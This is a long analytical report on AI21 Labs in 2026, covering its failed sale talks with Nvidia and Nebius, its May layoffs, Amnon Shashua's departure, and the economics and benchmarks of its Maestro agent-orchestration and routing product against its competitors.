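| AI21, reported Nvidia price | $2–3 billion | about $50 million | 40–60 |
| Mistral | about $14 billion | about $400 million | 35 |
| Cohere | $7 billion | about $200 million | 35 |

Nvidia would have paid a higher multiple of revenue for AI21 than investors were paying for either competitor, although AI21's revenue had been flat for two years. The $50 million revenue figure may be too high. Globes reported only "a few tens of millions of dollars", and at $30 million the multiple would be between 67 and 100.

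The technology doesn't explain the price either. AI21 had published Jamba's design and weights, so Nvidia's engineers could study the models without buying anything. Maestro is a better explanation. Globes reported that it was growing faster than AI21's other products, that the company's best people worked on it, and that it might be what attracted a buyer. But Maestro was less than a year old, and its sales were already part of that modest revenue.

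The remaining explanation for Nvidia's interest is AI21's staff, as Calcalist had reported. Most of them held advanced degrees, and few other teams in Israel had trained large language models. Nvidia was also expanding in the country, where it had about 5,000 employees and was planning a campus in Kiryat Tivon, in the north, for up to 10,000 by 2031. Two hundred experienced people would have helped, but they were only 4 per cent of the 5,000 it would need to double its Israeli workforce. Nvidia could have hired some of them individually for far less than $10 million each, but it could not easily have got a whole team already used to working together that way.

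Nvidia could afford the reported price of $2 billion to $3 billion for AI21. Three billion dollars was about 5 per cent of its roughly $60 billion in cash, and because Nvidia was already a shareholder in AI21, part of any payment for the shares would have come back to it. Its earlier Israeli deals suggest a lower price, though. According to Calcalist, Nvidia paid a combined $1 billion for Deci and Run:ai, whose software makes AI models and chips run more efficiently.

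Most likely, $2 billion to $3 billion was the price AI21's owners wanted, and Nvidia never offered it. Globes had reported in December that AI21 was asking for more than $2 billion and that the interested companies expected to pay much less. In May 2026 Calcalist reported that the shareholders had been seeking $2 billion to $3 billion and that prospective buyers had refused to pay it. The owners seem to have been slow to lower their expectations. In April, when Nebius had replaced Nvidia as the likely buyer, Globes reported estimates that they were still hoping for several billion dollars.

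## The May 2026 restructuring and the Nebius agreement

### Why Nebius was interested

Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI, grew out of Yandex, the Russian search company. After Yandex sold most of its operations to a group of executives close to the Kremlin, its founder Arkady Volozh and several colleagues used their knowledge of cloud computing to start again. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq, but many of its senior executives live in Israel and it has a major development centre in Tel Aviv, Globes reported in April. Israel also chose the company to build its national supercomputer, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer*.

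When The Information reported in April 2026 that Nebius was in talks to buy AI21, Nebius had a market value of $32 billion, and its share price had risen about sixfold in a year. It had a $27 billion agreement to supply Meta. Nvidia, an investor in AI21, had said it would also invest $2 billion in Nebius.

Nebius could have afforded AI21, though not easily at the $2 billion to $3 billion its owners hoped for, which was 6 to 9 per cent of Nebius's market value. That was at least five times what Nebius had agreed to pay in February for Tavily, a year-old Israeli start-up whose software lets AI agents search the web. The Tavily deal was worth up to $400 million.

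Companies that rent out AI chips have trouble standing out, because their competitors can buy the same chips from Nvidia. Software that runs on the chips gives customers a reason to stay, and Nebius spent much of 2026 buying such software. Calcalist described the Tavily purchase as part of a plan for a single platform where customers could build and run agents, and expected AI21 to add language models to the platform.

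AI21's models were probably the least useful thing it could offer Nebius, which already had a service called Token Factory for inference (running a trained model to answer requests). When Nebius announced on 1 May that it was buying Eigen AI, a specialist in making models run efficiently, it said Token Factory covered all the major open-source models. Nebius could have added Jamba2 without buying anything, because the model was free to use. Maestro was a better fit because it complemented Tavily, which lets an agent look things up. Maestro works out which models, tools and steps the agent should use. AI21's engineers also knew how to train models and keep them running.

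The talks were over by 18 May, less than six weeks after they became public. AI21 later confirmed to Calcalist that the two sides had discussed either an investment or a sale. No report gives an offer from Nebius or identifies which side ended the talks. Price was the most likely obstacle, given what the owners were asking. Nebius was also getting similar skills elsewhere. In the first twelve days of May, it had announced two deals for teams of inference specialists.

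### What AI21 announced on 18 May

AI21 told its employees that it would lay off about 110 of them and keep about 70. Most of those laid off worked in Israel, according to Ynet's *Amnon Shashua’s AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*.

Calcalist reported that AI21 kept mainly its research and product-development staff and laid off people in nearly every other function. AI21 did not publish a breakdown, but people close to the company told Calcalist that it was going back to "pure technology development, with less need for marketing and sales". The company could still hope to improve its product, but it had very few people left to sell it, which made a partner with its own customers much more valuable.

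The savings were large for a company with revenue of no more than about $50 million a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee costs $200,000 a year in pay, office space and equipment. Then the annual cost of staff falls from

180 × $200,000 = $36 million

to

70 × $200,000 = $14 million.

The $22 million saving does not include the computing that AI21 no longer needs to train new models for sale. But the company also gave up any revenue from its models, and it has not said how its revenue was split between models and Maestro.

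After AI21 ended standalone sales, businesses could no longer pay it for a Jamba model by itself. Customers who had already downloaded the weights could keep running them under the licence, but they had less reason to expect a better version.

Reports differ on whether AI21 also stopped developing Jamba. Calcalist wrote that the company would halt development of the whole family, while Globes wrote that the remaining staff would keep improving its language models' algorithms. Both could be true if AI21 stopped preparing new Jamba models for release but kept some model research going for Maestro. That would fit AI21's own statement, in which it promised only to stop selling the models. A full new generation of Jamba looks unlikely with 70 people and no model sales to pay for it.

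AI21 gave other reasons besides the weak income from its models. It said many organisations had built AI agents and were now struggling to run them well and adapt them as the business changed, so it would put all its resources into that problem. It also said that "developments in the AI field", which it did not name, had forced it to re-examine everything it did. It promised to help the departing employees find new work and predicted "an accelerated growth path" for itself.

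### The contracts announced with the layoffs

On the same day as the job cuts, AI21 announced that it had signed contracts worth tens of millions of dollars for Maestro with "major international customers", including Nebius. It also announced partnership agreements with several companies that would base part of their activities on Maestro, including the Israeli website builder Wix.

The "tens of millions" of dollars in this announcement was the total for the first group of agreements, which covered several customers. AI21 named only Nebius among them, and CTech and Globes gave no amount for Wix. Seven weeks later, CTech wrote that AI21 had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars with Nebius alone. The reporter Meir Orbach made the same claim on the Hebrew news site Ynet in Orbach (2026), *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* (roughly, "After layoffs of more than 60% of employees").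 Orbach wrote both stories, so this is one report in two languages. The Hebrew version also counts AI21's unfinished $300 million round as money raised, which is a reason for caution about its other sums. Nebius may well account for most of the total, but AI21 has not said so.

AI21 also did not say how long the contracts run. Over one year, $40 million would almost replace the company's previous revenue. Over four years, it would bring in $10 million a year, less than the $14 million that 70 employees would cost in the example above. The sum was small for Nebius. It had revenue of $582.3 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to CTech's *Nebius’ AI infrastructure boom is bringing it deeper into Israel*, so $50 million was about eight days' revenue.

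Calcalist took the announcement's mention of Wix as an attempt to project "business as usual". It pointed out that Wix was hardly a leader in AI and had lost nearly half its market value since January, leaving it worth about $2.3 billion. The fall in value is a fair worry, because a customer under pressure may cut its spending. Wix's standing in AI is a weaker objection, because companies that lead in AI can optimise their own agents. Maestro's natural customers are businesses like Wix, which need agents that work but specialise in other things. The announcement did not indicate how much Wix would use the system or pay for it.

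### Two readings of the Nebius agreement

AI21 says Nebius is a customer and partner that will build Maestro into its cloud services, where companies renting Nebius's computing power can use it. AI21 also says it remains an independent company.

The day after the announcement, Calcalist published a very different account. Its sources said Nebius was paying AI21 tens of millions of dollars for the team, in a deal resembling an acquihire. Calcalist expected a significant part of the engineering team to move to Nebius, whose Tel Aviv offices are in the Acro Tower.

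AI21 denied that the company had been sold, but that would be true even if it had made a licence-and-hire deal. It also acknowledged that it might leave its offices, a large floor leased when it had around 250 employees. A company of 70 would want to leave anyway. But Nebius was already looking for more space in its own building, and it would be an odd landlord for AI21 to choose if AI21 were only its supplier.

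On 12 May, six days before AI21's announcement, Nebius (2026) announced a deal of this kind, under which it was taking on the core team of Clarifai, an American AI software company, and licensing Clarifai's technology. SiliconANGLE (2026) called it an "acqui-hire". The deal is a useful comparison because Nebius published most of its terms.

| | AI21's account of its deal | Calcalist's sources on the AI21 deal | Clarifai deal |
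|---|---|---|---|
| What Nebius gets | Maestro for its cloud services | Mainly the engineers | Engineers, patents and a licence |
| Money | Part of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars | Tens of millions of dollars | Undisclosed |
| Staff | No transfer announced | Much of the engineering team moves | The founder and selected engineers and researchers join |
| Technology rights | Nebius integrates Maestro; no licence terms given | No terms given | Nebius buys patents and takes a permanent, non-exclusive licence |

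The Clarifai licence lists what Nebius does not get, such as older image-recognition models and anything connected with Clarifai's work for the US government. No comparable details are known about Maestro. If Nebius has exclusive rights to Maestro, AI21 cannot offer it through other cloud companies. The agreements with Wix and other customers suggest that AI21 kept the right to sell Maestro itself.

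The "tens of millions" in the two accounts may well be the same money. If Nebius signed a large contract for Maestro and AI21's engineers did the work in Nebius' building, AI21 could truthfully call the deal a commercial partnership, and an insider could reasonably describe it as paying for the team. The difference would be who employs the engineers and who directs their work. Neither company has published the contract.

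Later events support AI21's account. Calcalist's prediction of a large transfer has had no visible follow-up, and by July the same news organisation was describing the deal as a contract, without mentioning engineers moving. CTech's *Nebius* page has no stories about AI21 staff joining the company. When CTech reported at the end of September that Nebius was considering another Israeli acquisition, the summary named Tavily, not AI21, as the earlier one. Shoham and Goshen were still running AI21 in November, and the company had a new product, which would have been very hard to release so soon after losing most of its remaining engineers. Some engineers may still have moved without anyone reporting it.

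The reported price also looks low for an acquihire. In October Nebius bought Inferize, an Israeli start-up with 17 employees whose technology cuts the time AI chips spend idle. Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026) reports a price of $100 million to $130 million, or $5.9 million to $7.6 million per employee. Even $90 million for all 70 people left at AI21 would be $1.3 million each. The comparison is rough because the Inferize price covered the whole company and its technology, but it suggests either that Nebius got much less than AI21's whole team or that AI21 had very little bargaining power.

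Nebius most likely signed a commercial contract that was large for AI21 and may have tied some of AI21's engineers closely to Nebius' work. AI21 could still end up depending on this one customer. Calcalist raised the possibility that AI21 would in effect become a development arm for Nebius, which could happen without any employee changing jobs. A $30 million contract would cover all of AI21's staff costs for about two years, at $14 million a year.

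### A new focus or a failed business

AI21 presented the restructuring as a decision to concentrate on its most promising product. Calcalist called the layoffs "a public acknowledgment of failure".

Some evidence supports the company's version. Globes reported that Maestro had been selling relatively well by AI21's standards, and customers had signed for more of it. The company also kept the people it needed to develop the product. A business that was only winding down would have had less reason to keep its researchers and let its sales staff go.

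The timing is harder to reconcile with a planned change of focus. People close to AI21 told Calcalist that it was already understood two years earlier that language models had limits and that the future lay in agents. But AI21 kept releasing Jamba models, the last one only four months before it stopped selling them. It had also spent much of the past year in talks to find a buyer, which would then have decided what to do with Maestro.

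Developments in the AI field don't fully explain AI21's difficulties. The market was hard for any mid-sized developer, but Mistral and Cohere faced the same free models and falling prices, and by May 2026 they had found far more customers and were selling several times as much as AI21.

Calcalist and the critics it cites gave several explanations for the failure. One is that AI21 spread itself too thinly by running a consumer app, a family of models and later Maestro at the same time. This is convincing, because a company of 200 people could not afford to do all of these things as OpenAI could. AI21 seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it stopped developing Wordtune in 2025 and gave up model sales a year later. Calcalist also thought the company had kept an expensive organisation for a breakthrough that never came. Revenue was roughly flat after 2023, yet AI21 still had 180 employees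 on the morning of the layoffs, which supports this view.

The critics also blamed Shashua's habit of trying to teach the market what it needs instead of adapting to it. AI21 did spend years telling businesses to care more about reliability than rankings. But Calcalist itself reported that Shashua had stepped back from running AI21 day to day, and Shoham and Goshen made that argument to customers at least as often as he did. Calcalist also suggested that Shashua may have been losing confidence in AI21 when he co-founded a second AI company in late 2023. AI21 was then completing its largest funding round at its highest valuation, so the new company is better evidence of divided attention than of lost confidence.

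The two accounts agree on the main fact, that selling models did not bring in enough money, and AI21 admitted this in its own announcement. The company also claims that it will grow faster with a single product, but nothing that happened in May could confirm that or rule it out.

### Shashua leaves

CTech reported on 7 July that Shashua plans to leave AI21 and its board. It quoted no reason from him but pointed to his growing involvement in other ventures, including Mobileye and Mentee Robotics, a maker of humanoid robots that he co-founded. Mobileye has since bought Mentee for about $900 million, according to Orbach.

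Mobileye soon looked like a poor explanation, because Shashua announced in the same month that he would also step down as its chief executive. Mobileye's share price plunged. He will probably stay on as an active chairman once the company finds a successor, according to Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* (2026). People familiar with his plans told Globes that he now wanted to spend most of his time on doubleAI, which he co-founded in late 2023 as AAI. Its progress had been slower than planned, and he thought he needed to return to intensive research to speed it up.

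Shashua started doubleAI with a group of his former doctoral students and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer. DoubleAI has raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation of more than $1 billion, in a round led by the American firm Lightspeed Venture Partners. Pitango, an Israeli venture capital firm that had also invested in AI21, took part. AI21 had been unable to raise such a sum since 2023.

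A week before the news of his departure, Shashua told Globes that doubleAI's training method had made one of Nvidia's software libraries run 3.5 times faster and had found many unnoticed faults. The company planned to release a language model for writing code within months, Gilead reported on 30 June. AI21 had left the business of selling models six weeks earlier, so Shashua, its chairman, was not setting up a direct competitor. He seems to have believed that a new model could still succeed, at least with a different method and a narrower purpose.

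Shashua's other companies were also in difficulty. Globes estimated that OrCam had lost 90 per cent of its value, and One Zero had accumulated losses of 1.2 billion shekels without reaching a profit. For years, his success with Mobileye had brought his start-ups money and connections, and investors had assumed he was several steps ahead of everyone else. By the summer of 2026 they were less ready to assume this, so his departure hurt AI21 less than it would have in 2023. The introduction to the founders' November interview with Gilead calls the parting "healthy".

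Neither CTech nor Orbach reports the size of Shashua's stake in AI21 or mentions a sale of his shares. Founders don't have to give up their shares when they leave a board, so unless Shashua has sold his, he still stands to gain if Shoham and Goshen can make Maestro profitable.

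## Maestro and the business of making agents reliable

After the cuts of May 2026, AI21's future depended mainly on Maestro. The system runs a task on one or more language models, checks the output against the customer's requirements and reworks whatever fails. AI21 launched it in March 2025 as a way to get more accurate answers. By mid-2026 the company was also promoting it as a way to run agents more cheaply.

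### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Shoham made the case for such a product in a March 2025 interview with Globes (*Yoav Shoham*). He said a business is dead if it is brilliant 95 per cent of the time and talks nonsense the other 5 per cent.

Nobody knows in advance which 5 per cent of the answers are wrong. Suppose a bank's system answers 1,000 customer questions a day and gets 50 of them wrong. The wrong answers are as fluent as the right ones, so staff would have to read all 1,000 to find them, and the bank would save very little work. If nobody reads them, 50 customers a day get false information about their money.

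How much reliability matters depends on the task. Shoham, an amateur sculptor, told Calcalist that two chatbots had given him logical-sounding arguments about a stone he couldn't identify. Mistaking chalk for flint does a sculptor little harm, but a mistaken decision to operate could seriously harm a patient.

Shoham also told Globes, citing Amazon Web Services, that companies launch only 6 per cent of the AI projects they test. He blamed this mainly on inaccuracy. A year later he told Calcalist that there were two more obstacles: AI systems are expensive to run and don't show how they reach their conclusions.

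The problem is worse for agents, whose errors build up from step to step. In a 2025 conference talk described in AI21 Labs' *AI all the work*, Goshen said language models were only about 90 per cent accurate on single tasks.

### How Maestro handles a task

AI21 Labs' *AI21 Maestro* lists among the product's uses loan applications, contract review, fixing factory equipment and answering the long questionnaires that software companies get from prospective customers.

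A company using Maestro gives it a task and a separate list of requirements, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch. The list might require Maestro to answer every question, base each answer on a company document, keep each answer to 150 words or fewer and avoid mentioning unreleased products. In an ordinary prompt, a model can ignore one instruction out of ten without any warning. Because Maestro receives the requirements as a separate list, it can score the output on each one. AI21 Labs' *Instruction Following Module* advises users to start with two or three clear, measurable requirements and add more later.

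Writing this list is harder than it looks. Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026) includes an AI21 post arguing that people often can't describe what they want until they see it. The post recommends that experienced builders work through imagined cases with the customer to find the real requirements. That is sensible, but it is closer to consulting than to selling software, and a company of 70 people can't do it for many customers at once.

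Maestro then makes a plan, which for the questionnaire might be to search the product documents, draft the answers, compare them with a list of unreleased products and put everything together. According to a marketplace listing by SoftwareOne, Maestro compares several strategies and estimates the success rate and cost of each before running one. It bases these estimates partly on offline simulations, in which it learns about the customer's data before doing real work.

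The customer can then pick one of AI21's models or a competitor's, such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, or let Maestro choose. The customer also sets a low, medium or high budget. A low budget gives a quick answer with light checking, while a high one allows many repairs and several attempts at once.

An ordinary agent leaves many of these decisions to the language model, which chooses its own next step and decides when it has finished. *Elevating long-horizon agentic tasks with orchestrated Test-Time Compute*, by Or Dagan, AI21's chief product and strategy officer, describes how Maestro instead makes the decisions about computing outside the model, weighing the likely benefit of more work against its cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth $2 and another attempt would raise the chance of getting one by 10 percentage points. The attempt is then worth 20 cents, so Maestro should make it if it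 costs 5 cents but not if it costs 30.

The checking follows a fixed cycle, which AI21 Labs' *Walkthrough Guide* sets out:

1. A model writes a first version.
2. Maestro gives each requirement a score between 0 and 1.
3. It revises the output for every requirement that scored below 1.
4. It repeats the scoring and revision until every requirement scores 1 or the budget runs out.

The last condition means a customer can still receive an output that fails a requirement. Maestro can therefore return a report with a score for each requirement. In the guide's example, the output meets two of three requirements, and AI21 suggests raising the budget or rewriting the one it failed. Customers can also see a diagram of the steps Maestro took, with confidence scores.

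This record may be as useful to a business as the repairs. In the bank example, a checker that passed every right answer and one in ten wrong ones would pass 950 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and flag the other 45. Staff could then read 45 answers a day instead of 1,000, and the number of wrong answers reaching customers would fall from 50 to 5.

### How much checking can help

In a hypothetical example of checking combined with repetition, a model gets a step right 60 per cent of the time. The checker again passes every right answer and 10 per cent of wrong ones, and the system repeats the step from scratch until an answer passes.

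The chance that any one attempt passes is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

Of the answers that pass, the share that are right is

0.6 ÷ 0.64 = 0.9375, or 93.75 per cent

and the average number of attempts is 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56.

The benefit is much larger when a task needs several steps in a row. With five steps, the chance that all are right rises from about 8 per cent (0.6^5) to about 72 per cent (0.9375^5). The system makes an average of about 7.8 attempts instead of 5, and checks each one. If a check costs as much as an attempt, the task costs about three times as much as before.

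Real tasks break both of the main assumptions, that attempts are independent and that the checker is good.

If a model gets a question wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. In the extreme case, the model always gets the same 60 per cent of questions right and the other 40 per cent wrong. Repeating a question from the 40 per cent then only gives the checker more chances to pass a wrong answer. Eventually it does, so the final answers are right 60 per cent of the time, the same as without checking.

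Limiting the number of attempts helps here. With at most three attempts per question, about 85 per cent of the accepted answers are right. The system accepts no answer on 29 per cent of questions, and it can pass those to a person. So besides controlling spending, a budget stops the system from retrying until a wrong answer is accepted.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) found a similar limit on mathematics questions. Beyond an average budget of about three, extra computing hardly improved accuracy, because the remaining questions were either easy already or too hard for the model. Giving more computing to the questions where it helped raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on a set of hard problems by 5.8 percentage points, compared with giving every question the same budget. On an easier set, where accuracy was already 94.6 per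 cent, the gain was 1.9 points. These results support Maestro's method of adjusting effort to the task, though the tests did not involve Maestro.

Maestro's attempts are less independent than those in the illustration, because it usually revises the failed version instead of starting again. It uses the scores to identify what to fix, which helps when an answer is too long. Revising is less useful when the whole answer is based on a misunderstanding, because the new version may repeat the misunderstanding.

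Maestro can use a language model as a judge to pick the best of several solutions to a programming problem, but AI21 has found a bias in how the judge chooses. Avraham reports in *All that glitters* that it favored short, tidy solutions that looked like textbook answers over messier ones that worked. AI21 first suspected that the judge had seen the test's answers in training, but the bias persisted on newer problems. More detailed instructions that put correctness ahead of style reduced it.

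A weak checker greatly reduces reliability. If the checker in the illustration passed half of the wrong answers, 75 per cent of the accepted answers would be right and the five-step task would succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

The quality of the check also depends on the requirement. An ordinary program can count words perfectly, but Maestro needs a model's judgement to decide whether a document really supports a claim, and that model can make the same mistake as the one that wrote the answer. Shoham told Calcalist that systems become more trustworthy as they rely more on proven outside tools, such as a calculator for arithmetic. But many of the things businesses care about, such as whether advice suits a particular customer, can't be tested with tools like these.

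### From better answers to cheaper agents

Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system* compared AI21's new business model to that of a company selling software by subscription. Such companies usually spend very little on each additional use, but Maestro may need a language model for every attempt and every check it makes to improve an answer. Shoham described a model to Calcalist as "a big, hungry beast" that costs more the more you use it. AI21 therefore has to control the cost of these repeated calls.

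One reason for AI21's emphasis on agent optimisation in 2026 is that an agent has many settings, which affect one another. For example, a company choosing among five models, four sets of instructions, three ways of searching its documents and three limits on repeated attempts has 180 possible combinations. Testing each on 100 sample tasks takes 18,000 runs, which cost $1,800 at 10 cents each, and the company has to repeat much of the work when a better model comes out.

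QCon AI's *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), the outline of a conference talk about Microsoft's competing product, describes improving an agent as a search. The developer lists everything about the agent that can change, chooses how to score the results, and lets a program look for the settings with the best score. According to the outline, most of the money goes on testing, not on the search program. An optimiser is therefore worth more if it can predict which combinations will do badly and skip them.

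In *Reaching SOTA Without Breaking the Bank*, Morag presents Maestro as a tool that predicts how different settings will perform and draws a Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on every measure. If one version of an agent is right 90 per cent of the time for 20 cents and another is right 88 per cent of the time for 30 cents, the second is not on the frontier, because the first is more accurate and cheaper. A version that is right 80 per cent of the time for 5 cents is on the frontier, and the customer has to decide whether 10 more points of accuracy are worth another 15 cents.

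AI21 announced an "intelligent router" on 25 June 2026, five weeks after the layoffs. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), the router finds wasted tokens in a company's agents and sends each task to the most cost-effective model, adjusting as models change. AI21 says the router saves a great deal of money without lowering quality.

The router is the clearest new product since May, but it is probably part of Maestro rather than its successor. AI Engineer's *Stop Chunking Like It's 2022* (2026), a conference page for a talk by AI21's Yuval Belfer, lists routing calls to different models among the company's tools for optimising agents, and the only product it names is Maestro. The introduction to Gilead's November interview doesn't name the new product that won Nvidia's support, so that product could be the router or something AI21 released later.

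The router has a different purpose, though, from the Maestro of 2025, which used extra computing to make an answer meet its requirements. The router starts with an agent that already works well enough and removes the computing it doesn't need.

The two ideas fit together better than they first seem to, because a good checker makes cheap models safer to use. Suppose a strong model costs 10 cents per call and a weak one costs 1 cent. The system tries the weak model first and calls the strong one only if the answer fails the check. If the weak model succeeds half the time, the average cost is

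1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 cents

instead of 10. With a free and perfect checker, trying the weak model first saves money whenever it succeeds more than one time in ten. With a bad checker, the customer saves the same money and gets wrong answers.

Demand for routers, the product AI21 had chosen, was strong by the summer. Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026) reported in August that companies were using them to cut the cost of running models by up to 30 per cent in some cases, and that many start-ups had entered the market. The payments company Stripe was reportedly in talks to buy one of them, OpenRouter, at a valuation of up to $10 billion, about seven times AI21's valuation in 2023.

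### AI21's published results

AI21 ran or published all the tests of its methods described here, and the early claims are the hardest to assess. When it launched Maestro in March 2025, the company said the system improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by up to 50 per cent on complex tasks. AiNews' *AI21 Launches Maestro, First Enterprise AI Planning System* adds that OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded 95 per cent accuracy with Maestro's help. The 50 per cent gain is the best case, and it could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent correct or from 60 to 90. All three models are long out of date.

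Some of AI21's later work concerns retrieval, in which a system finds the passages it needs before answering. Retrieval programs usually cut documents into chunks of one size, but small chunks preserve details while large ones keep more context. According to Plushcap, AI21 stored the same documents at several chunk sizes and merged the search results, which improved retrieval by between 1 and 37 per cent without retraining any model. The range is wide enough that some customers would hardly notice the improvement.

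AI21 tested its methods on two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and SWE-rebench, which use real faults from software projects. Dagan reports that Maestro did better than conventional methods on SWE-bench at a lower cost, by running several attempts and deciding along the way which to continue. On 4 June 2026 AI21 announced that it had resolved 60.9 per cent of the issues in SWE-rebench, which it called a record. A coding agent normally explores the program before writing a solution. AI21's agent wrote rough solutions first and used them to work out which parts of the program to read. AI21 said this was more accurate than the baseline, a ReAct loop in which an agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and cost no more.

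Its most striking result came on 24 June on DeepResearch Bench II, a test of agents that write research reports, with 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria written by experts. AI21 took existing reports from the seven agents ranked 7th to 13th, none of which had scored above 45, and merged them in pairs until one report was left for each task. The merged reports scored 64.38, the highest on the leaderboard.

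This shows that mediocre agents can miss different facts and so find far more together than any one of them does alone. But the test gives heavy weight to the number of relevant facts in a report, which favors a method that collects facts from seven reports. A customer would have to pay for seven reports and six mergers to get one final report, and would care as much about mistakes in it as about missing facts. The result is an impressive demonstration of what several agents can do together, but weaker evidence that Maestro saves money.

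AI21's April tests were closer to what its customers need because they measured accuracy and cost together. Morag used BrowseComp-Plus and the original version of DeepResearch Bench. BrowseComp-Plus tests whether an agent can find and combine information from many documents. *DeepResearch Bench* describes 100 doctoral-level research tasks in 22 fields, with separate grades for the quality of a report and the accuracy of its citations. The title of Morag's post claims state-of-the-art results.

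AI21 and Sail Research both claim the lead on BrowseComp-Plus. Sail's *Let the tokens flow. Sail powers efficient, reliable deep research* reports 90.72 per cent accuracy, at a cost per query of 15 cents on Sail's own service, 97 cents on OpenRouter and $2.11 at OpenAI. Sail sells the computing, so it has as much interest in these figures as AI21 has in its own. If Sail's figures are roughly right, some customers could save more by changing the company that runs their models than by optimising their agents.

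AI21 lacks a result from a customer. These tests do not show how often Maestro's answers were right in a bank or a shop over several months, or how much staff time it saved. Shoham told Calcalist that the French retailer Fnac first used AI21's technology for product descriptions and then, once it trusted the results, for thousands of replies to customer-service questions. That is the right kind of evidence, but his account includes no error rates, and he did not say how much of the improvement was due to Maestro.

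### Stronger models and larger competitors

The main objection to Maestro is that customers may soon not need it. Language models keep getting better, and the companies that make them are building their own tools for running agents. Customers would have little use for a separate product if models rarely failed or came with their own checkers.

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much improvements in models would hurt this business. The table uses the same checker, which passes every right answer and a tenth of wrong ones, and changes only the model and the length of the task.

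| Success per step | 5 steps, no checker | 5 steps, with checker | 50 steps, no checker | 50 steps, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 72% | almost 0% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% | 0.5% | 58% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.5% | 61% | 95% |

On five-step tasks, the checker adds 64 percentage points for the weakest model and only about 4 for the strongest. On fifty-step tasks, it adds more than 30 points even for the strongest. Better models therefore make checking less useful only if people keep giving them short tasks, and companies are more likely to give them longer ones. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, in which case the checker would have to improve too.

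Shoham answers the objection similarly. He told Globes that models "will always have some degree of inaccuracy", so businesses need a system that supervises them. In the same interview he claimed "almost zero errors" for Jamba, a less believable statement that would leave Maestro with very little to correct.

However, customers who need a supervising system may not buy it from AI21. Shoham himself pointed out to Calcalist that ChatGPT already has a system that decides which model or tool to use. Large developers have since gone much further. On 21 April 2026, a week before Morag's post, Haas and Tadepalli (2026), in *Deep Research Max*, announced new Google agents that research a question across the web or a customer's own sources. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, ten days after AI21's layoffs, together with Dynamic Workflows, a tool for running agents. Towards AI's *Claude Opus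 4.8 Is Better, but Dynamic Workflows Are the Bigger Story* (2026) considered the tool more important than the model.

AI21's best answer to these developers is that Maestro works with everyone's models. Anthropic and Google have little reason to recommend each other's models, even when a cheaper one would do the job. AI21 can do so more freely because it no longer sells its own Jamba models.

The argument is much weaker against the big cloud companies, which rent out models from several developers. Microsoft's Foundry service has an agent optimiser, which was still in preview in August, according to Microsoft's *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* (2026). By November Microsoft had linked it to records of how agents perform in real use and to comments from experts, which it uses to propose and rank changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, according to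 InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). This is very close to what AI21 means by agent optimisation. Microsoft already has the records of every agent that runs on its service, whereas AI21 has to persuade each customer to share them.

Amazon has a similar tool, AgentCore Optimization. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing the agent performance loop*, it suggests improvements based on records of past use and then tests them, partly by giving different versions to different users. It too was in preview when Amazon announced it.

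Some of Maestro's competition is free. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar et al., 2026) presents MOAR, an optimiser for programs that use language models to process large collections of documents. MOAR rewrites a program in many ways, such as splitting one difficult question into two easier ones, and searches for versions that are both accurate and cheap. On six sets of tasks, it was 27 per cent more accurate than the next-best optimiser and matched that optimiser's best accuracy at 55 per cent of the cost. Anyone with capable engineers can download the code. MOAR handles a narrower range of work than Maestro, but document processing is one of the main things AI21 wants to sell.

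Maestro will probably appeal most to businesses that use models from several developers, have strict requirements and lack the engineers to build their own checks. These businesses will still compare it with whatever their cloud company already offers. Since December 2025, customers have been able to run Maestro in their own private section of Amazon's cloud, as AI21 Labs' *AI21 Launches Maestro on Amazon VPC* announced. This lets AI21 reach large companies without a big sales team, but Amazon also offers those customers its own optimiser.

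## What Nvidia announced in Berlin and what the founders said afterwards

After the layoffs, AI21 needed a partner to help it sell. In November, Globes wrote that AI21's new product had won an "embrace" from Nvidia, but very little public information exists about what that involves.

### The keynote of 21 October

Jensen Huang spoke to about 3,000 developers, analysts and journalists in Berlin's Tempodrom auditorium, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He spoke mainly about Europe's shortage of computing power. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, while the United States has 75 per cent. Huang proposed a ready-made data centre that arrives in a box like a shipping container, which he said would cut setup time from months to days.

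He also presented a safety system that uses OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source software for keeping AI agents within limits that the companies running them choose. The system also uses Nvidia chips, one of which came from the company's engineers in Israel.

Much of the rest was about robots and driverless cars. Liang (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* that a robot demonstration showed weaknesses in movement and in understanding instructions. Tal Shahaf of the Israeli news site Ynet wrote that the speech ended with a row of robotic ducks that followed Huang around and obeyed his commands.

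### AI21's place in the speech

The claim that Huang called AI21 a "key partner" in Berlin is unconfirmed. The Associated Press reported that he often mentioned European partners such as Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Audi, but neither its story nor Globes' *Nvidia unveils Israel-developed AI agent protection architecture* (2026) mentions AI21.

The omission from Globes is more telling than the one from the international news agency, which had no particular reason to mention an Israeli company with 70 employees. Globes was writing for Israeli business readers, its reporter was in Berlin as Nvidia's guest, and the article is about Israel's part in the new safety system. It would have been a good story for those readers if Huang had singled out AI21 for praise five months after it dismissed most of its staff.

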